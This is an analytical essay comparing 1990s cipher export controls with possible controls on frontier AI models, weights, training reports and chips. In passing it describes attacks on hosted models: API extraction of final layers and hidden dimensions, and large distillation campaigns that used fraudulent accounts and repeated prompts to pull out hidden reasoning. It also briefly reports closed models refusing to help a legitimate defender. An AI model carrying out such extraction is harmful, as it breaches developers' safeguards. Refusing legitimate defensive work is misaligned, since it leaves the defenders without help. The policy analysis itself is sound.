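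The ministry proposed automatic licences for open-source releases and left existing publications alone, rather than requiring an ordinary licence for every release of a large model or its training methods. Its stated aim was to support open-source development and international exchange, and BIS gave similarly practical reasons when it exempted published weights in 2025. A government might therefore leave publication largely free for practical reasons, not only because of constitutional limits.

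Even without those limits, know-how is difficult to control because people carry it in their heads. The ministry's three situations for registration involve owning, licensing or taking control of a technology. They do not clearly cover an engineer who takes a job in Singapore and remembers how their former employer trained its last model. The ministry also has not announced an equivalent of the US deemed-export rule, so explaining the method to a foreign colleague in Beijing would not clearly count as an export.

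## What ciphers and models reveal once people can run them

Under China's draft, a company would not need a licence to let foreigners use a restricted model through a website. But people can learn something about a system by using it, even if its maker publishes nothing. In the 1990s, engineers worked out several secret ciphers from the products that contained them. AI companies now accuse competitors of using their models' answers to train new models.

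### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

An army can replace a lost key with a new one, but if it relies on a secret design, losing one machine may force it to replace all its equipment. A designer who expects the enemy to learn the design can also publish it first and let other cryptographers look for flaws.

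The principle does not require anyone to publish a cipher. The NSA has kept many of its designs secret, but a former official told the researcher Steven Bellovin that its staff assumed the first unit of any new device would end up in the Kremlin.

### RC4, CSS and A5/1

Ronald Rivest designed RC4 in 1987, and RSA Data Security sold it as a trade secret. It was one of the two algorithms that qualified for easier export in 1992. In September 1994 someone anonymously posted its source code to an internet mailing list. People who had licensed RSA's software found that the posted code produced matching outputs. The other algorithm, RC2, leaked in 1996.

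The leak did not immediately make RC4 unsafe, but over the following years researchers found serious weaknesses, including some that helped break the first encryption system for Wi-Fi. The internet's main standards body banned RC4 from secure web connections in 2015, 21 years after the leak.

The Content Scramble System (CSS), introduced around 1996, encrypted films on DVDs with a 40-bit cipher. In October 1999 three programmers released DeCSS, a free program that could decrypt the discs. Two stayed anonymous. Norwegian prosecutors charged the third, Jon Lech Johansen, but the courts acquitted him.

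The DVD industry's licensing body sued people who distributed the program. In 2004 a California appeals court ruled for one of them, Andrew Bunner, because the evidence did not show that CSS was still a trade secret when a judge ordered him to stop. The judges in *Corley* had upheld a similar order under a copyright law that does not depend on secrecy. Neither ruling made the cipher secret again, and the companies behind a later disc format chose AES, a published cipher.

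A5/1 encrypts calls between a GSM mobile phone and the network. Its general design leaked in 1994, and in 1999 Marc Briceno reverse-engineered the full algorithm from a phone. He also recovered A5/2, a version deliberately weakened for some export markets. That month, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner showed that cheap equipment could probably break A5/2 in real time. Phone makers eventually dropped A5/2.

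| Cipher | Designed or introduced | Full design public | Time secret | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC4 | 1987 | 1994 | 7 years | Anonymous posting |
| CSS | About 1996 | 1999 | 3 years | Analysis of a DVD player program |
| A5/1 | 1987 | 1999 | 12 years | Analysis of a phone |

These three are known because their secrecy failed, so they may exaggerate how quickly secret ciphers become public. Ciphers in closely guarded military equipment may have lasted much longer. But a phone or DVD player has to run its whole cipher, so the algorithm is inside a product that anyone can buy. Once one person works it out and publishes a description, nobody else needs to repeat the work.

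Encrypted messages alone would have revealed far less about a cipher, because the output of a good cipher looks random. A company that ran a secret cipher only on its own server could therefore have kept it secret for longer. Keeping an AI model on a server protects it less, because the model's answers contain some of what it has learned, which is what makes them useful.

### What a download of weights discloses

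An open-weight model is closer to the DVD player. To run it, a user needs the architecture, including the number and size of its layers, and every parameter. The developer has to supply all of this, so nobody needs to reverse engineer it.

A downloaded model does not come with its training data, the order in which the data was used, the settings for each stage of training or a record of failed experiments. Researchers can sometimes extract memorised passages from a model, but this recovers only small fragments of the data. Although someone who copies A5/1 from a phone can build another phone, downloading a model lets people run and adapt it without showing them how to train the next one.

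Inspecting a model's weights cannot settle where its training data came from, as a dispute over the Chinese company DeepSeek shows. DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model with a technical report that put the training cost at $5.6 million. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency called this figure misleading in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, arguing that it left out the true cost of data that DeepSeek had taken from American models.

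### What a hosted model discloses about its design

Outsiders can learn some facts about a model's design even when the company keeps the weights on its own servers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered a mathematically equivalent form of the final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The final layer converts the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible next word. They also learned the models' hidden dimensions (the lengths of the lists of numbers passed between layers), which were 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage.

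"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" also reported finding the hidden dimension of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering the model's whole final layer would cost less than $2,000. The paper did not give the dimension, but Matthew Finlayson and two colleagues independently estimated it at about 4,096 in the same month. OpenAI and Google changed their services to make such measurements harder.

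These findings showed that outsiders can learn some details of how a hosted model is built. But a competitor who knew the hidden dimension and the final layer would still lack the other layers, the data and the training method. The companies could also change the service in response, while a phone maker could not change millions of handsets it had already sold.

Competitors have since become more interested in the reasoning that newer models write out before they answer. Companies often hide this text or show only a summary, because it is valuable training material. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one laboratory tried more than 12,000 different requests to obtain Claude's hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory reused the successful ones on a larger scale.

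OpenAI made a similar accusation on 30 September. Downing (2026) reports in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* that OpenAI recorded 16,000 attempts by 4,000 accounts to extract hidden reasoning, and that it linked the campaign to people connected with the Chinese company Moonshot. OpenAI tightened its protections. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of the link to Moonshot.

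### The distillation allegations

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that a developer can target particular skills by choosing which questions to ask. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions. The dispute is about competitors who distill those models without permission.

Early in 2026 Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, and OpenAI complained to Congress about DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. On 23 February Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

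In its September report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories and gave totals for five of them. The totals cover periods of different lengths, so the last column of the table shows daily averages.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
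| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

The other two laboratories appear to have collected conversations through intermediaries. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax secretly ran a service that resold access to American models.

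These totals do not measure how much training data each laboratory obtained. For example, Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and presented its answers as coming from their own models. It says Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges for training. Zhipu used Claude partly to grade and clean text it had already collected.

Anthropic attributes the campaigns with high confidence to particular laboratories, based on internet addresses, account records and information from other companies. Outsiders cannot examine most of this evidence. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these laboratories and argued in its February account that distillation strengthens the case for controls on advanced chips.

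The US agencies named six firms, adding StepFun to five that Anthropic had accused, and claimed that distillation was the core of the firms' strategy. Their advisory says DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in early 2025, and neither of those American models was released until later that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but in that case their dates are wrong.

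The agencies also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was available for three days in June and again from 1 July, and researchers were discussing Kimi K3 by 23 July, so Moonshot had less than four weeks to collect and use the data. That may have been long enough to improve a late stage of training, but most of the work on such a large model must have happened earlier.

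### The replies

None of the three firms accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several researchers disputed the American claims about Kimi K3 in July, citing the lack of evidence, and that some credited Moonshot's own technical innovations.

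China's commerce ministry responded to the US agencies on 9 September. Its spokesperson called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson added that some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies.

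The ministry is right that the technique is common. But its comparison with American use of Chinese models is weak where those models are open, because their developers invited people to download and adapt them. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the laboratories used false identities and stolen payment cards to get access. The spokesperson did not address those claims.

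### How much capability transfers

The best test would be to train a Chinese frontier model once with the disputed data and once without it, then compare the results. Nobody has published such a test. The US agencies say that distillation shortens development and cuts costs, but give no figure for either. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, also considers the size of the transfer unclear.

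Smaller experiments show that training a model on another model's reasoning can greatly improve its performance on some tasks. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes training Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on reasoning from three commercial OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from under 1 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent. Training on the questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3 per cent.

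The benefit was much smaller on MATH, a harder set of problems. Training on questions and answers alone brought the small model to 11 per cent, and including the commercial models' reasoning brought it to between 12 and 16 per cent. The GSM8K result may partly reflect the model learning how to set out an answer, since a score below 1 per cent is surprisingly low for a model of this size. The experiment shows that reasoning text can be valuable, but results from a model this small are a poor guide to what Alibaba or Moonshot gained.

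People who train models disagree more about how much distillation helps a laboratory than about whether it works. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) draws on his experience at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other models. He thinks copied answers mostly give a new model a starting point, and that the larger gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards correct solutions. He also thinks Chinese laboratories could pay human experts to write the starting material, but that distillation is cheaper and faster.

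Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges that the distillation campaigns Anthropic described in February had a very mixed impact. It accepts that well-chosen data can greatly improve a model in one area and help a lab catch up. But much distillation is routine work, such as tidying existing data, that several companies' models can do.

Anthropic is more worried. It says its own experiments produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and software tool use from fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected. It also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges barely mentioned those subjects. It did not publish the size of these gains.

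The laboratories' behaviour is some evidence that the answers are valuable. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. Companies would probably not go to this much trouble for data that barely helped them. But the data could save months of work without being enough to produce a leading model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a laboratory catch up, and that it would have to develop better methods of its own to overtake the rival.

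### Limiting what the answers reveal

Companies can reduce how much useful training data their services give away. *DistillGuard* (2026) compares several defences and finds that withholding the model's reasoning works best, though only for tasks that depend on reasoning. Rewording answers while keeping their meaning has little effect. Blocking distillation is also hard, because a single distillation request looks like any other customer's request.

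Anthropic now gives customers summaries of Claude's reasoning and can ask suspicious users to prove their identity. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's early results suggested these and other measures cut the data distillers obtained by 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic said its filters wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1 per cent of harmless requests.

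The reduction may not be enough, because even 1 per cent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be 1.5 million. *The Distillation Game* found that another model can still learn from summaries, although they are less useful than the full reasoning. The laboratories may also find new ways round the safeguards.

### What a ban on publishing training details could protect

If a government banned a laboratory from publishing its training methods but let it keep offering the model as a service, competitors could not work out the choice of data, the settings or the failed experiments from the model's answers. The most valuable secrets would be the problems and methods used for reinforcement learning, if Beren is right about where the largest gains come from.

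Most developers of closed models already keep these details secret, so a ban would change little for them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its combined index of benchmarks. Voluntary secrecy has therefore not kept competitors far behind. Secrecy probably accounts for only part of that gap, because the leading American companies also have more computing power than most rivals.

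A ban would matter more for a laboratory that would otherwise publish its methods, or for a discovery that competitors could not soon make. It would be less effective while competitors could use the finished model for research. A stolen cipher chip offers no comparable help with designing the next cipher, but according to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build its reinforcement learning systems and to study new model architectures.

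If the weights were open, a ban on the training report would protect even less. Anyone could run the model, read all its reasoning and train another model on its answers, and no company could close their account. They could also adapt the weights without knowing how the developer had produced them. Someone who wanted to misuse the model would gain little from the report. The ban would mainly slow a laboratory that wanted to train a comparable model from scratch, and the developer could release a better open model before that laboratory finished.

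## Where the 1990s regime differs from controls on frontier AI

In December 2026, an American laboratory is freer to publish a frontier model than a cryptographer was to post an encryption program in 1997. It is less certain whether it may let foreigners use the model remotely, an activity the encryption rules barely covered.

### One laboratory and four acts

The table lists four ways a California laboratory might share its frontier model and compares each with its nearest equivalent under the encryption rules of 1997. The Commerce Department had just taken over control of most encryption exports from the State Department.

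| What the laboratory does | Nearest equivalent in 1997 | US law in December 2026 | What a restriction would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts the weights | Posting a strong encryption program: licence | No licence | A new BIS rule |
| Posts the training code | Posting encryption source code: licence, though none for the same code on paper | No licence | A new BIS rule, with a higher risk of losing in court |
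| Publishes a training report | Publishing a paper about a cipher: no licence | No licence | A new statute and proof of grave harm |
| Offers remote use | Encrypting foreigners' messages on a US server: probably no licence | Usually no licence, but BIS briefly required one by letter in June | A statute on remote access, for a secure legal basis |

A laboratory's freedom to post weights depends on the publication exclusion, which applies only if readers may share the item with others. WilmerHale pointed out in *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) that an open model's licence terms could therefore affect whether its weights counted as published. If a laboratory let people download a model but forbade them to share copies, the weights might not qualify.

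To restrict the posting of weights, BIS would need both a paragraph in section 734.7 like the one on gun files and a new licence requirement to replace ECCN 4E091. It could adopt both without asking Congress.

Controlling training code would take more work. According to WilmerHale, even the 2025 rule did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or supporting code, so BIS has no earlier entry to revive. A developer would also have a better case in court, because programmers read source code and *Junger* still binds federal trial courts in four states.

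Mark and Scher think Congress would have to act before officials could restrict publication of a training report. They expect courts to apply the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it decides something of great economic or political importance. Even with a statute, officials would have to pass the test from the Pentagon Papers case.

Remote use is the least settled of the four. The 1997 rules dealt with sending encryption software abroad or making it available for download, and a foreigner who used a program on an American server received no copy. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic nonetheless required a licence for remote use, and BIS has never published its reasoning. Mayer Brown describes two readings of the letter. On the broad reading, any company that sells AI services to foreigners, or employs foreigners to maintain its systems,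 might need a licence. On the narrower one, BIS was concerned only with models whose answers could support cyberattacks. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS firmer authority over remote use.

Congress could also regulate models outside export law. Mark and Scher discuss a system in which developers would need approval before training a model, releasing its weights or selling access to it, much as aviation regulators certify an aircraft's design. Such a system would go further than the encryption controls, which never restricted what encryption Americans could use within the United States.

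### Files and hardware

Bernstein's encryption program filled fewer than four printed pages, and an ordinary computer could run it. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 2 terabytes and would need 25 Nvidia H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the weights.

The size of a very large open model does little to prevent copying, because someone with a gigabit internet connection could download 2 terabytes in about four and a half hours. Hardware is a more serious obstacle. Few people own machines that can run such a model, so most users depend on a company that runs it for them, and a government can regulate that company. In the 1990s, the government had no comparable way to stop someone from running PGP on a home computer.

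People can use a large open model without buying the hardware to run it, because hosting companies sell access. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates that a long simulated cyberattack costing about $85 to run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 would cost $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, at DeepSeek's advertised price. An American rule could reach hosting companies in the United States but would have trouble stopping a customer from using one elsewhere.

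Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open models are also small enough to run on a personal device. For these models, the comparison with PGP is close. Hardware requirements make controls more practical only for the largest models, and this advantage shrinks as smaller models improve.

### What a reader can build

Someone who wants to reproduce a model from a training report has to collect the data and pay for the computing, which implementing a cipher specification does not require. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. At 40 per cent of that speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2025 US rule. A laboratory with newer chips could finish sooner, but very few readers of a training report could attempt such a run.

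The government would therefore find it harder to show that a report was dangerous in itself. It would also have less need to suppress the report if it could keep chips away from the readers it feared. Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. They point out that much of the science behind the atomic bomb was public before the war, but that building the weapon took a huge industrial effort.

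Training reports can still be harmful, because the few organisations that could use one are the rivals the government worries about most, and they already have chips. A published method that halved the computing needed for a model would help them as much as doubling their supply of chips. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* says DeepSeek's V3 and R1 achieved leading performance with clever algorithms and limited computing power. A government that relies on chip controls therefore has some reason to care about what its own laboratories publish, even though most readers could not use it.

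### Why laboratories withhold training details

Karn, Bernstein and Junger sued because they wanted to distribute code. Academic cryptographers needed publications for their careers and wanted colleagues to test their ciphers. The leading American AI laboratories mostly prefer not to publish. Vagle observes that they have traditionally kept their weights private, run the models on their own servers and sold access.

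Money explains much of this. Once a developer publishes its weights, other companies can host the model and compete on price without paying to train it. Hedlin reports that some open-weight developers have struggled to raise capital because investors doubt the economics of giving weights away. Publishing training details similarly lets competitors skip failed experiments on which a laboratory may have spent a great deal before finding a method that works. A detailed list of training data could also help copyright owners sue.

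AI laboratories also cite safety as a reason for withholding details. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, architecture, data and training method out of the technical report, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered, and Hitachi's reasons for withholding part of the M6 cipher are unclear in the same way.

Companies that already keep their training methods secret would resist a ban on training reports less than cryptographers resisted the encryption rules. Most of the burden would fall on universities and on companies that publish openly. BIS can also control methods that a laboratory keeps secret, whereas the cryptographers of the 1990s removed their ideas from the export rules by publishing them.

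### Interception and dangerous capability

The government restricted encryption mainly to preserve its ability to intercept communications, so it did not need to keep strong ciphers from everyone. Even small inconveniences helped, such as those involved in downloading Netscape's 128-bit browser.

Controls meant to stop a dangerous use of AI have to be much stricter than the 1990s controls on ciphers. Someone planning a cyberattack will put up with an awkward download, and one group with the right model may do serious damage even if everyone else obeys the rules. Keeping strong encryption from 95 per cent of foreigners might have satisfied the NSA in 1995, but keeping a dangerous model from the same share could fail completely if the remaining 5 per cent included the attacker.

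A temporary control can also serve some of officials' aims. In June, for example, the government wanted a few weeks to strengthen its own defences. AISI similarly describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for people who defend computer systems. A control can serve that purpose even if everyone eventually gets an equally capable model.

How much a restriction helps depends on who would otherwise use the model. Just Security's essay on open-source models argues that a state such as China may already have powerful closed models, whereas small groups depend more on open ones. A ban on publishing weights would therefore do more against criminals and terrorists than against a rival government. Chip controls are better suited to slowing a government or a large company.

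Restrictions can also harm defenders. The encryption controls left many Americans with weak browsers. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, suffered an intrusion. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that the company used a Chinese open model to help contain it, because leading American closed models could not identify the company as a defender and refused to process the evidence. The incident is a reason to give defenders reliable access to capable models, which a closed service could also provide if it had a better way to identify them.

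### Outside review

Cryptographers can publish a cipher for others to examine because its users keep their keys secret. An open model has no equivalent of the key, so anyone who downloads the weights gets all the model's abilities. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore gives much less support for publishing weights than for publishing ciphers.

Review still has value because AISI's researchers need access to weights for some of their safety work, and people who study a published model may find faults that its developer missed. But, as AISI also stresses, a developer cannot withdraw published weights. If the model is hosted instead, the company can add a filter the same day it learns of a flaw.

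Other forms of review carry less risk. Just Security's essay suggests outside audits, public reports on models, and restricting the most dangerous models to vetted researchers, who could examine every component. This restriction would give up one benefit of open publication, that anyone can review a model without approval.

A training report is closer to a cipher paper in this respect. Readers can look for mistakes in the method or question the choice of data without receiving a working model. A ban on such reports would remove most of the benefit of outside review to prevent a harm less direct than that of releasing weights.

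SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as calling open weights without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) explains that Anthropic wants compulsory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, tighter chip controls and action against large-scale copying. The law firm finds the company's concerns about cyberattacks credible, but warns that restricting access could favour large AI companies, which include Anthropic.

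### Foreign availability

In the 1990s a programmer abroad could write a cipher as strong as any American one, because the methods were public and a 128-bit key was equally hard to guess wherever the software was written. American companies led in convenient products, but they had no lead in the underlying capability that an export rule could protect. President Clinton's 1996 order responded by making foreign availability irrelevant to export decisions.

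The United States has a short lead in AI. AISI tested two Chinese open models and looked for the closed models that performed about as well. One set of tests had 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. Another test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Open model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap between releases |
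|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Network attack | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Probably more than 7 months |

From these results, AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind in cyber capability. For models released between January and September 2025, it had found a gap of six to ten months. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it had fewer network tests and the simulated networks had no active defenders. It also thinks its methods slightly underestimated what the open models could do.

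Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 at the end of July, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's cyber results fit AISI's earlier estimate of the cyber gap between open and closed models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also cites outside data that put the general gap at four to eight months, which is consistent with Epoch AI's average of four months since January 2026.

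AISI warned that its estimate did not predict when open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large advances in April. If the same gap did apply, open models would have matched those two between August and November, and would match Fable 5 between October 2026 and January 2027.

Foreign availability therefore depends on timing in a way it did not for ciphers. For a few months, a control on a new closed model may deny foreigners something they cannot get elsewhere, but after that it may achieve very little. The 2025 rule on weights allowed for this with a moving threshold.

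Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the government's reversal in June showed how hard it was to sustain such a restriction while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. This is true of the software flaws in Amazon's report, which Anthropic said less capable models could also find. The argument is less convincing for Fable 5 as a whole, because GLM-5.2, the strongest open model AISI had tested by July, at best matched closed models from February. The government also gave different reasons for lifting the order: its new evaluation of the risks and Anthropic's promises about security.

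Chinese open models are also spreading for reasons other than capability. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that they made up 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face over the previous year, and that developers had built more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family. These figures suggest that many developers would have an acceptable substitute if American laboratories stopped publishing weights, although downloads do not measure how many people use a model or how well it works.

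### Whether controls on software must fail

Opponents of AI controls often argue that governments cannot contain software, and they have good examples from encryption, such as PGP and the code on Karn's disk. Just Security's essay on open-source models predicts that export controls on open models would be just as porous. Developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access, while foreigners could still get the files through theft or intermediaries. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare.

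These arguments are persuasive about files already published, but weaker against controls on hardware and on closed models, which stay on a company's servers. Even for published software, the encryption rules did not fail completely, because they probably slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products.

Critics of AI controls often accept that the controls can cause delay. Just Security's essay on technological power says that export controls "may buy time" but can no longer determine which country leads in AI. It warns that a ban on American open models would leave other countries to build on Chinese ones. Hedlin also opposes a ban and wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers who produce safe and capable open models.

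In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026), a former State Department lawyer, takes a position between these critics and the supporters of a ban. He agrees that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work "only at the right chokepoints", meaning the resources or services that users cannot easily do without.

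Regulators could try to control a model's answers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, another article by Khawam, argues that policymakers have neglected how export rules apply to technical information that a model produces. A hosted service can refuse to give such information to a particular customer. Nobody can impose that check on a person who runs an open model privately, so it would do little to control the use of open weights.

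### Computing power

Controls on computing power are more promising. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train a frontier model, and governments can track a shipment of chips much more easily than a copied file. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75 per cent of the world's computing capacity. Regulators of cryptography had no comparable hardware to control, because any office computer could run a strong cipher.

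The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule on chips for data centres that serve companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries takes this approach. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the bureau says it will decide applications case by case and wants to stop those companies from training or running advanced models on American technology.

Morrison Foerster explains that the rule applies above a total of 12 million on BIS's scale of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the limit. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The limit therefore catches clusters much smaller than a frontier laboratory would need for training. BIS also adds together data centres that share their work over a network, which makes it harder to avoid the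 limit by splitting a cluster.

Export controls on chips still apply after the chips leave the United States. A data centre in Malaysia that later takes on a large Chinese customer may need a licence to do so, even if the original shipment was legal. BIS could write a similar condition for model weights, but it could not find everyone who had downloaded them.

Enforcement is still difficult. In July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had reached restricted Nvidia chips through infrastructure in Thailand, according to ComplexDiscovery. In November BIS added a general licence requirement for five countries, including Thailand. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between firmly enforcing chip and computing-power controls and adopting a more transactional policy towards China. Rhodium Group expects the government to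 settle somewhere between the two.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are unlikely to remain a reliable chokepoint, because of smuggling, weak enforcement and algorithms that need less computing. It recommends several layers of control, including limits on access to running models. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* also argues that the debate focuses too much on chips, and draws attention to cloud services, identity checks and monitoring.

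These objections show that chip controls will leak and may weaken over time, but not that they will fail the way controls on published ciphers did. Someone who obtains one copy of a program can make enough copies to supply the whole world, but a smuggler can't copy chips. A company also needs computing for each additional model it trains, so even a partial shortage can keep slowing it down.

Chip controls offer much less protection once a capable model's weights are public. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, and a small group may need only a few rented machines. If the government's main fear is misuse of an open model, it has to act before the developer posts the weights, but export law currently allows the developer to post them.
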